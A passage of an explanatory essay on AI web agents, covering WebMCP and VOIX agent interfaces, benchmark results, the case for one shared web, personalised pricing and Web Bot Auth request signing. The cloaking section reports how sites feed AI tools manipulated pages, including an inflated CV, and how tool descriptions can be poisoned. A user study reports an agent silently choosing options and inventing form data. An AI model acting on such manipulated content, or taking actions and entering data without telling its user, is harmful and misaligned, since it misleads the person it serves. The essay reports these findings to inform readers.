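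nekuda's figures from August 2026 are lower still. The median task on a human page cost between 2 and 11 cents, depending on the agent. Tokens had not become dramatically cheaper, since dividing the median costs by the median token counts gives roughly $0.80 to $2.40 per million. The agents got through a task with about 15,000 to 46,000 tokens, partly because many of the tasks were questions that took only a step or two.

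Caching reduces the bill further because many AI companies discount text that the model has recently processed, such as the instructions an agent resends at every step. Suppose repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price and the million-token page stays the same for all 20 steps. The first reading costs $2 and each of the other 19 costs 20 cents, so the $40 task now costs $5.80. The structured version falls from 20 cents to about 3 cents. It is still 200 times cheaper, but it now saves $5.77 instead of $39.80. Caching helps much less when the agent keeps opening new pages, as it does when comparing hotels.

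### How a site declares what an agent can do

Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Building the Web for Agents*, turned the idea into working software called VOIX. A developer adds two kinds of tag to a page's code. A "tool" tag names an action, describes it in ordinary language and lists the details it needs. A "context" tag contains facts about the page's current state, such as the dates a traveller has already chosen. Software in the browser collects the tags and passes them to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the details. The page's own code then carries out the action. The website has no access to the traveller's conversation with the model, and the model receives only what the site has put in the tags.

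WebMCP is a similar proposal with more powerful backers, since engineers at Microsoft and Google edit the draft. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), a site can either annotate a form it already has or define a tool in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. A simplified tool for the hotel might look like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "check_rooms",
  description: "List free rooms and total prices for given dates.",
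  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      arrival: { type: "string", description: "YYYY-MM-DD" },
      nights: { type: "integer" },
      beds: { type: "string", enum: ["double", "twin"] }
    },
    required: ["arrival", "nights"]
  },
  async execute({ arrival, nights, beds }) {
    return findRooms(arrival, nights, beds);
  }
});
```

The description helps the model decide when to use the tool, and the schema lists the details to supply. The traveller's agent would send an arrival date in May, the number 2 and the word "double". The hotel's `findRooms` function would return a short list of rooms, so the agent would not have to click through a calendar. The ordinary search form could use the same function.

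Cloudflare's *WebMCP* documentation follows a booking on a demonstration site for a hotel chain. The agent uses one tool to search for hotels in Paris, and the page then offers another to filter the results, for example to hotels with breakfast. After selecting a hotel, the agent calls a tool that starts the booking and another that sends the guest's name and email address. The last tool waits until a person presses "Confirm Reservation" in the browser.

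Anthropic introduced an older standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024 to connect AI systems to outside services. One of Lù and colleagues' objections to MCP is that it doesn't directly keep track of what an agent is looking at. An agent that has received a list of shoes, for example, must request the whole list again to have it sorted by price. WebMCP meets this objection because its tools work inside an open page, where the list is already on display. *When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) likens MCP to a company's call centre and WebMCP to an expert in its shop.

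Their other objection applies to both. Each site chooses its own names and inputs, so one hotel may use `check_rooms` where another uses `find_availability`, and the agent has to learn each site separately. Lù and colleagues want the same action to work on every site. That would require hotels to agree on what a booking involves, which is harder than agreeing on how to describe a tool.

WebMCP is still an experiment. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft is not on the standards track of the W3C, the web's main standards body. Chrome is testing WebMCP in versions 149 to 156 on sites that sign up, and Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) lists version 157 as the estimated release. Microsoft opened its own trial, which expires on 17 November 2026, according to its *WebMCP* registration page.

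### What the comparisons found

An early study by Song, Xu, Zhou and Neubig compared agents that only browsed, agents that only called APIs and hybrids that could do both. It tested them on WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing agents. The hybrids did better than the agents that only browsed, and the quality of the APIs made a large difference, according to Schultze and colleagues. But the agents that Song and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

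Steiner and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They filled their four shops with 4,421 product offers and set 91 tasks, from finding a particular processor to completing a purchase. Four models attempted the tasks in four ways. Some agents used the ordinary pages. Others searched an index that the researchers had built by crawling those pages, and could call functions to buy things. A third group called each shop's own functions through MCP. The last group used NLWeb, which lets an agent query each shop in plain English and returns the answer in a standard format.

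| How the agent reached the shops | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Search index | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The ordinary pages came last on every measure. Agents on those pages had to use each shop's own search box, whereas the other three routes used a newer kind of search that matches by meaning. Some of the gain probably came from this better search, which would help human shoppers too. The search index did best, and to find products it needed only shop pages that a crawler could read.

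A purpose-built interface didn't always help with buying, either. GPT-4.1 completed all the purchasing tasks on ordinary pages but only 73% through MCP. Declared functions also take up room in the model's limited input. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that MCP software usually puts every function's description and results there, so the input may fill up before the task is finished. The published version of the shopping study (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2026) covers only two of the models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The three alternatives beat ordinary pages by 11 percentage points in task completion and used between half and a fifth of the tokens on search tasks.

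Schultze and colleagues tested whether developers could learn VOIX quickly. Over three days, 16 people with mixed experience built six applications, including a fitness planner and a drawing tool, and gave VOIX an average usability score of 72, above the typical 68. The researchers then timed 11 tasks. VOIX took between 0.9 and 14.4 seconds, while Perplexity's Comet browser took between 4 seconds and almost 4 minutes on the ten it completed. Rotating a green triangle took 1.1 seconds with VOIX and 89 seconds with Comet. These gaps are too large to be chance, but they are weak evidence of how much the interface itself contributed, because the systems ran on different models, most tasks ran only once, and the applications had been built to work with VOIX.

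The largest test of WebMCP so far, by nekuda, covered 49 tasks and 2,352 runs. Ora's *nekuda.ai WebMCP audit* (2026) shows that nekuda makes a WebMCP plugin, so the company has an interest in the result. However, nekuda published the results of every task, including those that went badly for WebMCP.

| What the agent used | Success | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP | 97–98% | $0.004–0.011 | 7–8 s |
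| DOM and screenshots | 94% | $0.091 | 24 s |
| Screenshots only | 86–91% | $0.020–0.108 | 23–45 s |
| Accessibility tree only | 84% | $0.026 | 22 s |

The task most like the traveller's was booking a haircut at the earliest free time. Agents using WebMCP succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts, typically taking 9 to 15 seconds and spending 1 to 3 cents. Agents using the human page succeeded in 22 of 27, but took between 44 seconds and almost 3 minutes and spent 7 to 39 cents.

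WebMCP agents failed only 25 times in the whole test, and 21 of those failures were on a single task, buying a T-shirt as a guest. None of their attempts at it worked, while agents on the human page succeeded in 14 of 27. nekuda doesn't explain why, but a missing or broken tool would produce this pattern. Every agent that relies on such a tool fails at the same task unless it can go back to the human page.

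These studies leave the average benefit uncertain. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues warn that earlier research on giving web agents tools often used small experiments and settings that were hard to compare. Some articles add to the uncertainty by attributing the results of *webMCP* (2025), a proposal that reports 57% fewer tokens in a test on a WordPress shop, to the similarly named but unrelated standard that Chrome is testing.

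### Which gains are left

The gain in reliability has shrunk the most, and a hotel no longer needs a special interface just to make booking by agent possible. In April 2025, Xue, Qi and colleagues found that many recent agents did no better on live websites than a simple agent from early 2024, with OpenAI's Operator an exception. Browser Use, which sells web agents, now reports 97% for its newest agent on the same set of 300 tasks, against 61% for Operator. A vendor's own score deserves some suspicion, but nekuda, which would profit from a larger gap between human pages and agent interfaces, also found agents succeeding on human pages 84% to 94% of the time. On its four longest tasks, which all involved a booking or a purchase, most attempts succeeded in 16 of 20 combinations of task and agent on the human page, against 15 of 20 with WebMCP.

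The cost advantage is large as a ratio, but it saves only 8 cents on a booking, which is irrelevant to someone paying for two nights in Lisbon. A company whose agents carry out ten million such tasks a month would save $800,000, so operators have a much stronger reason to want these interfaces than their users do. The saving is larger for longer tasks, because an agent on a human page has to reread it at every step. In nekuda's test, WebMCP was 6 times cheaper for simple questions and almost 12 times cheaper for the longest tasks.

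Speed matters when somebody is waiting. A traveller talking to a phone at a station would notice whether a booking took ten seconds or three minutes, and so would anyone who relies on an agent to operate a website by voice. The difference wouldn't matter if the agent worked while the traveller slept.

Safety might be the best remaining reason. The hotel could offer agents a tool for changing dates but none for deleting an account, and could hide card numbers from them. Someone still has to enforce these limits, because an agent that can also use the human page can get around them. The tools also add a risk. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that tools' names, descriptions and timing strongly influence what agents do, so a site has to protect its list of tools as carefully as its login page.

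### Would the hotel build one?

The operator gets most of the savings on AI, but the hotel pays for the interface. The hotel would get fewer botched bookings, a lighter load on its server and some influence over how agents use its site. Whenever something called a tool, the hotel would also learn that software was probably using the page, though not who operated the software or for whom.

For now, agents account for a tiny share of web traffic, and most of them can't use WebMCP tools. In July 2026, Google's Gemini in Chrome was the only agent that called them, according to AgentReady's *WebMCP Origin Trial* (2026). An agent also has to open a page to find out whether it has any tools, so adding them won't bring the hotel new visitors. Chrome for Developers describes WebMCP as meant mainly for a browser on the user's own computer with a person present, so it suits a cloud agent such as Muse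 less well.

Maintaining the interface may cost more than building it. If the hotel adds a pet fee to its booking form and forgets to update the tool, agents will quote the wrong price. Schultze and colleagues consider this a serious problem for large, old websites, and add that it is hard to decide how much a tool should do. A tool that only presses one button is easy to maintain but saves little time, while one that books an entire stay is fast but fails when a guest wants something its designer didn't foresee, such as a cot or a different room on the second night. Lù and colleagues hope that coding agents will do much of the work of building these interfaces. Agents probably will write much of the code, but somebody at the hotel will still have to decide what agents may do.

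The hotel can add tools for agents without building a complete second interface. A tool that shares its code with the human search form, like `check_rooms`, takes little work to maintain, because a change to one changes the other. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that people and agents can use the same interface at once, and advises web teams to study how agents already use their site before adding anything. If the hotel found in its records that agents were struggling with the calendar, it could add a tool for dates and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

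*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, proposing that sites publish separate versions for people and agents during a transition, then move to a standard that puts agents first. The savings measured so far are too small to justify that for a hotel whose guests and their agents can already book through the ordinary page.

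## Why keep one web for people and agents?

Some writers think that giving people and agents separate versions of a website would be a mistake even if it saved a business such as a hotel a lot of money. Separation can be mild, such as an optional booking tool for agents, or harsher, with agents getting different pages, different prices or no access at all. Most arguments against separation concern the harsher forms, which some websites already use because they fear losing money.

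### Choosing your own software

One argument for keeping a single web is that a traveller who sends an AI agent to find a hotel room has just picked a different browser. A browser acts for its user, as the term "user agent" implies, and users already choose software that changes how they use a website. One guest may block advertisements on the hotel's website, a blind guest may listen to it through a screen reader, and another may let a password manager fill in the login form, all without asking the hotel for permission.

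The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, defended this freedom in a brief supporting Perplexity in its dispute with Amazon, joined by Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations. They describe Perplexity's Comet as an ordinary browser with an assistant attached. Only the browser, on the customer's computer, exchanges data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers work out what the assistant should do next. They argue that if Amazon could forbid this, websites could also forbid screen readers and password managers. Small companies already face such threats. In 2020 Facebook warned the developers of Friendly Social Browser that they might be breaking anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook looked to its users.

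Agents closely resemble screen readers. *HIDAgent* (2026) points out that both must interpret what an application displays and send it commands, so they need similar permissions. One prototype in the paper captures another device's screen, picks out the controls and rebuilds them as an accessible web page. A rule against software that reads a page and presses its buttons would cover this prototype as well as Muse.

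Unlike a screen reader, an agent may choose the room and send the form itself, but people have always been free to send someone else to do their shopping. A better objection is that websites agreed to different terms. Cloudflare describes the browser as a compromise between users, who want to do as they like with a page, and publishers, who want control over every pixel. Browsers allow ad blockers but have restricted them, and accessibility standards, often backed by law, let people use pages without seeing them. Publishers accepted these terms to be on the web. AI assistants often fetch a page's raw data without displaying it, and the publisher can't tell whether one person will read the result or a company will train a model on it. This objection applies much more to fetchers and crawlers than to an agent that opens the hotel's page in Chrome.

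Websites can refuse software that behaves badly, even if users are free to choose it. The hotel can block a browser that sends a thousand requests a second, for example. The argument only counts against a hotel that refuses a well-behaved agent because it is an agent.

### Research and competition

Journalists and researchers also rely on software that browses for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation recounts that ProPublica reporters wrote a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky used automated browsers to send enquiries to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed by civil liberties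 groups in the same case, adds that such tools mostly do what a researcher could do by hand, but fast enough to study a large platform.

These audits work only if the site mistakes the software for an ordinary customer. If Amazon had recognised ProPublica's program, it could have shown the program a better ranking. Compulsory labels would therefore weaken such research even if every site let the researchers in. The Airbnb study also involved the kind of deception that disclosure rules aim to prevent, because real hosts answered guests who did not exist. According to the brief, though, testers who pose as tenants or job applicants have long helped to expose discrimination. That seems a good reason to make an exception for research, but not to let every agent pass as a person.

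Competition also suffers if a shop can block software that compares it with its rivals. The brief cites an estimate that suppressing airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year, with fares sometimes rising by more than 20%. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon. According to Engadget, Amazon also has a feature called Buy for Me that buys from other brands' websites, which seems inconsistent with its objections to Comet.

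Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, argues in *Consumer Agents* (2026) that the law should protect software of this kind, because sellers profit when comparing offers is tiring. Showing fees late in the checkout raised spending on the ticket site StubHub by 21%. People on Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, paid about 30% more for prescriptions because they had picked the wrong plan. An agent could save buyers work by checking the final price on twenty sites for them.

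Van Loo would also consider a legal duty of loyalty for some of these agents, since people may trust them too much. The danger is greatest when the agent's maker sells its own goods or advertising. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for open technical standards and market rules so that independent agents can compete with the big platforms' agents.

Sites reply that they are protecting their customers. Where it can, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that use a customer's login details to move money. Its finance chief has warned that customers who share those details could be liable for what the agent does. The bank has a strong case, because a mistake could empty an account. But a shop that worries about theft can check the payment without blocking agents from comparing its prices.

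The brief opposes only the use of an anti-hacking statute, which carries criminal penalties, to enforce a site's preferences about browsers. An appeals court set aside an order against Perplexity in August 2026, and the dispute continues. The brief's objection does not extend to separation in general, because a hotel can offer agents an optional interface, or ask them to identify themselves, without threatening anyone with criminal penalties.

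### A page that only agents see

A site that recognises agents can show them a different page from the one people see. Security researchers call this cloaking. Fraudsters have long used it to show search engines and security scanners a more respectable page than the one people see.

In *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), the security company SPLX reported testing AI products with websites that served them different pages from the ones people saw. Its website for an imaginary product designer showed people an ordinary professional biography and gave AI tools a page full of criticism. The researchers also invented five job candidates and asked AI models to score them. The weakest, Natalie Carter, came last when the models read the page meant for people. When the server gave them an inflated CV instead, Carter came first by ten points, according to CyberScoop's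 *OpenAI's Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*. In a small test in *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025), altered pages of technical documentation misled all three models.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a hidden instruction, but the trick with Natalie Carter's CV worked without one. An agent can report a false page accurately, so a better model won't help unless it can find out that other visitors see a different page. The agent's user is unlikely to notice either. Ivan Vlahov, an engineer at SPLX, told CyberScoop that someone who clicks the agent's link gets the ordinary page and may conclude that the AI made things up.

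SPLX's server identified AI tools by their User-Agent header alone, so agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to deceive. Zychlinski advises operators to do the opposite of labelling their agents and vary their technical details until they blend in with human visitors. Hiding would give only partial protection, since Wang and colleagues could recognise agents by how they typed and scrolled. Still, a label lets a site easily and reliably single out agents and show them different content. To expose this, someone would have to visit without a label and compare the two versions.

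Software can also receive a different page from the one people see, even when nobody means to deceive it. In the autumn of 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested how AI search services fetch and read web pages (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). None of the services read text that appeared only through JavaScript, so they would miss a hotel's prices if its page loaded them this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also answered some users' questions from copies of pages fetched for other users, and these copies could be from half an hour to more than a day out of date. A traveller might be told that a room is available when someone else booked it the night before. An agent that opens the live page in a real browser should avoid both problems.

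Websites may treat even a real browser differently when software controls it. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites earlier research in which a crawler retraced the pages that 30 people had visited. The crawler missed fingerprinting, a way of recognising a browser by its technical details, on 45% of the websites where those people had encountered it. This may be partly because the crawler clicked on less than the people did.

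### Would shops charge agents more?

Shops have sometimes charged people more because of where they live. In 2012 researchers found that some American web stores set prices by the customer's neighbourhood, inferred from their IP address, and that poorer customers paid more on average, according to *Personalised Pricing* (2025). The tutoring company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring, depending on the area. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to face the higher prices, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). These cases did not involve AI agents, and such practices may be rarer than people suspect. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) reports no known hard evidence that airlines personalise their fares.

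Separate interfaces would make it easier for sellers to charge people and agents different prices, and harder for anyone to notice. Either group could end up paying more, because a seller who can tell customers apart charges most to those who are least likely to go elsewhere. An agent that checks twenty hotels in a minute is very likely to go elsewhere, so a hotel might charge agents less than people. But if the hotel knew that a traveller had told the agent to book only that hotel, it could charge the agent more. Hedges (2026) made a similar complaint about prices based on personal data in testimony to the US Senate. People need to compare prices objectively, and they can't when each customer sees a different one.

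In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market to see how sellers would react to agents. Language models played 200 renters and six rental companies, and half the renters received an assistant. Each contract included an extra that renters paid for unless they cancelled it online in time. When the companies could not change their terms, assistants with authority to cancel saved their users $13.70 a day. When the companies could adapt, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate, winning back about a third of the saving and leaving users with $8.70. People without assistants paid about 40 cents more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

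The companies in this market could not see who had an assistant, so they could not charge assisted renters a separate price, but they could make cancelling harder. Renters with an assistant cancelled in time on 97% of rentals, but on no more than 13% when the company accepted cancellations only by phone. A company that recognised agents could impose the phone rule only on them and so annoy fewer customers.

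The simulation is weak evidence about real prices. The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while at most 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. The effect on people without assistants also depended on how the companies behaved. In a simpler version that used fixed rules instead of language models, those people paid $3.60 more a day.

It is fair for a hotel to charge agents a fee if they cause extra costs, the fee is visible, and the traveller can avoid it by booking in person. Extra costs don't justify a price that the hotel conceals from everyone else.

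### People without agents, and people who need them

A second web could also draw money and attention away from the first. *Incidental UI, essential UI* (Marmorstein, 2026) distinguishes pages that people use only to get something done from programs that they value using, such as games or music software. Marmorstein expects agents to replace an electricity company's website, because little is lost when an agent sets up the payment. That is convenient for customers with a good agent, but those without one still have to pay their bills on a page that the company has less and less reason to maintain.

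When agents and people share a web page, its owner has a reason to keep it usable for both. For example, if a hotel's booking calendar is unlabelled, neither agents nor blind guests can use it, so labelling it for agents also helps blind guests. If agents had their own interface, the hotel could serve them there and leave the calendar broken.

Some disabled people want to use agents themselves. *Morae* (2025) cites research in which agents made computers easier for blind and low-vision people to use than traditional screen readers did. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a 31-year-old engineer with very little sight using Comet by voice to configure a product on a shopping site and fill in a form on a government site. He liked how fluid and flexible it was. But Comet gave no sound while it worked, chose an option for him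 without telling him, and put invented data into the government form. One expert user can't represent everyone with poor sight, but these faults would be a problem for any user.

A government office has good reason to worry about invented data, and a well-designed tool that reads the form back before sending it might serve this user better than the ordinary page. But blocking his agent would only return him to the page he finds hard to use. An exemption for disabled people would help, but he would have to reveal his disability to get it. Detectors may also cause trouble for people who don't use an agent. Someone who navigates by keyboard with a screen reader doesn't move a pointer as most people do, so a detector trained on pointer movements might mistake them for software.

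Small agent makers could also lose out. Cloudflare blocks bots by default unless it has verified them, and Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, note that a bot that loses its trusted status loses it across Cloudflare's whole network. A student who writes an agent over a weekend can't employ people to deal with this, as Meta can. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel, and suggests simpler registration and exemptions for small operators. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins* raises an open question in competition law about whether big platforms may jointly block independent agents or favour their own.

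Sites have reason to trust unknown software less, since they have no record of how it behaves. Cloudflare nevertheless proposes judging any new method of controlling access by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device or browser and use the web with it. A system that admits only agents from a short list of companies fails that test.

### Is "human or bot" the wrong question?

Cloudflare argues that sites should judge visitors by what they do: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Site owners want to know whether a visitor is attacking the site, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, or why a customer has suddenly logged in from a new country. Most of the usual worries about agents are likewise about what a visitor does rather than whether it is human.

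| What worries the site | What it needs to know | Does it matter whether the visitor is a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | How many requests arrive, and how fast | No |
| Misuse of accounts | Whether the account's owner approved the action | No |
| Copying | What the visitor keeps and republishes | No |
| Unseen advertisements | Whether somebody looks at the page | Yes |

AI services can differ greatly in how much load they put on servers. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services typically sent one request for each question, while xAI's sent six. When a page was missing or forbidden, xAI's service requested it between 4 and 14 times. None of the services waited when a server returned a "try again later" response.

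Limiting requests would solve most of this without classifying anyone. But xAI's requests looked like those of an ordinary browser and came from more than a thousand networks, so a site would struggle to connect them. Knowing who operates an agent would help, which is a reason to label agents rather than build a second web for them.

### Advertisements that nobody sees

Advertisers pay for human attention, and an agent that loads a page with an advertisement doesn't supply any. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents and training crawlers from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service. Lee and Becker explain that an advertisement shows that the owner meant a person to see the page. The block also covers assistants that only fetch a page to answer a question, but not search crawlers, because they tend to send visitors back. Owners can change the setting.

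Five months earlier, Cloudflare had seen no meaningful difference between a person booking concert tickets and an assistant doing so. The two positions are compatible, because a ticket seller earns its money from the sale, while a newspaper earns some of its money from people looking at its pages. But the default is crude. A newspaper may show advertisements on every page, including the one where readers cancel their subscriptions. The default also makes no exception for an agent used by a low-vision reader. And it can stop only the agents that Cloudflare recognises, which gives an advantage to agents that hide their identity.

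Publishers have lost a lot of traffic to AI. Srinivasan cites a Pew study in which people clicked on a search result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary, and 15% when it didn't. Tailwind, which makes popular software for designing web pages, lost 80% of its revenue and laid off three quarters of its engineers. Its founder said AI coding assistants now wrote the code, so fewer programmers read the documentation, where they used to discover the company's paid products.

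Google's summaries kept readers on Google, and programmers stopped needing Tailwind's documentation because their assistants could already write the code. Neither loss came from agents that browse and buy, so blocking the traveller's agent would not bring these readers back.

Blocking can also send agents elsewhere for the same information. PPC Land reported that in a June 2026 test on 100 business software products, agents ran into access errors in nearly a third of runs, and many took prices from other people's blogs instead. Columbia Journalism Review found that OpenAI's Atlas browser reconstructed a blocked PCMag article from other sources. The blocked site got no reader in either case, and the software companies also lost control over which prices their customers saw.

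However, sites that can neither block agents nor earn money from them may put everything behind a login. Cloudflare and Srinivasan both fear this, and Cloudflare expects it would end offers such as three free articles a month. Making every reader sign in leaves the web less open than asking agents to identify themselves, so people who want to keep a shared web have a reason to accept labels for agents.

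Srinivasan thinks that sites are losing "experiential control", the power to decide what customers see, in what order and in what context, which is a broader loss than advertising revenue. When an agent reports only a room and a price, the hotel loses the chance to show its terrace and suggest breakfast. Some of this control helps guests, who ought to see the cancellation terms before they pay, but some exists to make them spend more, such as showing fees late in the purchase, as StubHub has done. Guests have no duty to sit through that. The hotel could require agents to pass on the cancellation terms without requiring guests to look at the terrace.

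### One set of content, two presentations

The hotel could keep a single record of the free rooms, the cancellation terms and the total price including all fees, and present it in two ways. People would see photographs and a calendar, while agents would receive a short list like the one the `check_rooms` tool returns. The traveller could still open the human page and check the total the agent reported.

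A shared record wouldn't stop a dishonest hotel from altering what it sends to agents. A law requiring hotels to offer people and agents the same terms, apart from any disclosed fee, would at least make this an offence. Consumer groups could test for it with unlabelled visits. The hotel could still limit agents' request rates and ask for their operators' names.

Payment may need a different arrangement. According to Engadget, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets compatible agents fill in the checkout page and submit the order after the buyer confirms it. The buyer takes over when a step requires authentication. A customer with poor sight could still use an agent for most of the purchase if the confirmation step worked with a screen reader.

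Sites can also set terms for what visitors keep. Lee and Becker describe an addition to robots.txt that Cloudflare is testing, with three levels of permission. The strictest lets a visitor interact with a page but not store or reuse its content, which would suit an agent that books a room. The middle level allows excerpts with a link back, and the loosest allows full reproduction. Bot operators can ignore these terms, as they can the rest of robots.txt.

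A travel blog funded by advertising would still need another way to earn money from agents' visits, however it presented its text. It could charge services for each page they fetch, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a service that keeps its copy can answer many people's questions after paying once.

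## How can an agent prove what it is and for whom it acts?

If the hotel asks agents to name their operators, it needs a way to check their answers, because any program can write "Claude-Agent" in its User-Agent header. Engineers have largely solved this problem and are turning the solution into a web standard. It is harder to identify which of an operator's customers sent the agent, and many customers would rather the hotel didn't know.

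### Signing a request

The hotel could check an agent's IP address, but operators often rent addresses from cloud companies, so the address may not show whose agent it is. An operator could also agree on a secret password with every site, but there are far too many sites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a method called Web Bot Auth that avoids both problems. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their document is a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets standards for how computers communicate over the internet.

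Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a computer generates together. The private key makes signatures. The public key can check them but can't make them. If Meta used the method for Muse, the traveller's booking would work like this:

1. Meta generates a key pair and keeps the private key on its own servers.
2. Meta publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its website, known as a key directory.
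3. When the agent asks the hotel for a page, Meta's software signs a short text with the private key. The text includes the hotel's address, the directory's address and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
4. The hotel's server reads the directory's address in the request, fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

A signed request for a list of rooms might look like this, with a shortened key name and signature:

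```
GET /rooms?arrival=2027-05-14&nights=2 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@target-uri" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1794830400;expires=1794830700;
                 keyid="ba3e64==";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:abc==:
```

The `Signature-Agent` line shows where the hotel can find the key. The next line lists what the signature covers and shows that it expires after five minutes. The last line contains the signature.

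An impostor could write Meta's address in the `Signature-Agent` line, but the hotel's server would then fetch Meta's real keys and find that none of them matched. This check works only if the server remembers which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could visit once under its own address to get its key stored, then return with the same key and Meta's address.

How much a signature protects depends on what it covers. The draft requires it to cover only the site's name and the directory's address. Anyone who got hold of such a signature could attach it to any request to the hotel until it expired, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The signature in the example above is safer because it also covers the type of request and the full address, including the dates. But a booking form usually sends the guest's name and card number in the body of the request,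 which the signature covers only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body's contents. A hotel that takes payments from agents would be wise to require a digest.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever signed the request held a key published at a particular web address, but Meunier and Major note that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". If the address is on Meta's domain, the hotel can reasonably conclude that Meta runs the agent. If the hotel doesn't know the domain, it can only recognise a returning visitor, but that still lets it limit or block the address, or gradually come to trust it. A blocked operator can register another domain and start again. The draft doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant to help honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

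A signature also doesn't show that an agent is being used for a legitimate purpose. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers for agents, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. But the signature proves only that a request came through Browserbase, so a customer testing stolen card numbers would have the same signature as one booking a holiday, at least until Browserbase noticed.

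The draft deliberately leaves out the traveller. Meunier and Major put both user identity and the recording of delegation outside its scope, and they advise against tying a key to one person because sites could use it to track that person. Extra signatures don't prove delegation. If the traveller's agent uses another company's cloud browser, the agent and the browser can both sign the request. This shows the hotel that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that the traveller had agreed to pay for two nights.

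A missing signature does not show that a visitor is a person. Most web requests are unsigned, and they may come from people, from scrapers that prefer to hide, or from agents whose operators have not adopted request signing. Agents that run on users' own computers are especially hard to cover, because an operator that copied its private key onto a million laptops could not keep it secret. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that an agent in the customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer.

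The hotel may also fail to reach the key directory, and then it can't tell whether a signature is real. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as "unverified" and keeping it distinct from one whose signature is wrong. Otherwise, if Meta's directory broke down for a day, the hotel would treat every Muse user's request as forged.

### Ezra and the four clients

Even if a hotel can reliably recognise Muse, it can't tell Muse's users apart. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If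 a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

The hotel has the same problem if a Muse user reserves twenty rooms with no intention of paying. It can either block Muse and lose the honest traveller's booking too, or accept the false reservations.

Websites could always turn intermediaries away and ask users to visit directly, as many do with VPNs. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working when agents make up most of the traffic. But Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare gives no figure for agent traffic today and no date for when it might overtake human browsing. Available measurements put agents at a tiny share of traffic, so most sites still lose little by blocking them. The argument is stronger for a business whose best customers have started to use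 agents.

Under Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle, sites and users should keep the same relationship, and the same responsibilities for security, whether or not there is an intermediary between them. Taken literally, the principle could give a hotel more information about travellers than it needs. A traveller who visits the hotel's site directly reveals an IP address, a rough location and cookies, and an agent in the cloud happens to hide most of this. The hotel needs to stop a person who reserved twenty rooms, but it can do that without knowing other travellers' locations.

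Google's anti-bot team took this narrower view in *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), its slides from an IETF meeting that July. The team asked for a way to tell an agent's users apart by pseudonym, so that sites would not punish everyone for a few people's behaviour. It said it neither needed nor wanted to know who the users were.

### Four tiers of identification

In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity system World ID, proposed a framework of this kind called Trusted Agent Delegation. A site would choose how much it needs to know about an agent's user, depending on the risk. The hotel might use the framework's four tiers as follows.

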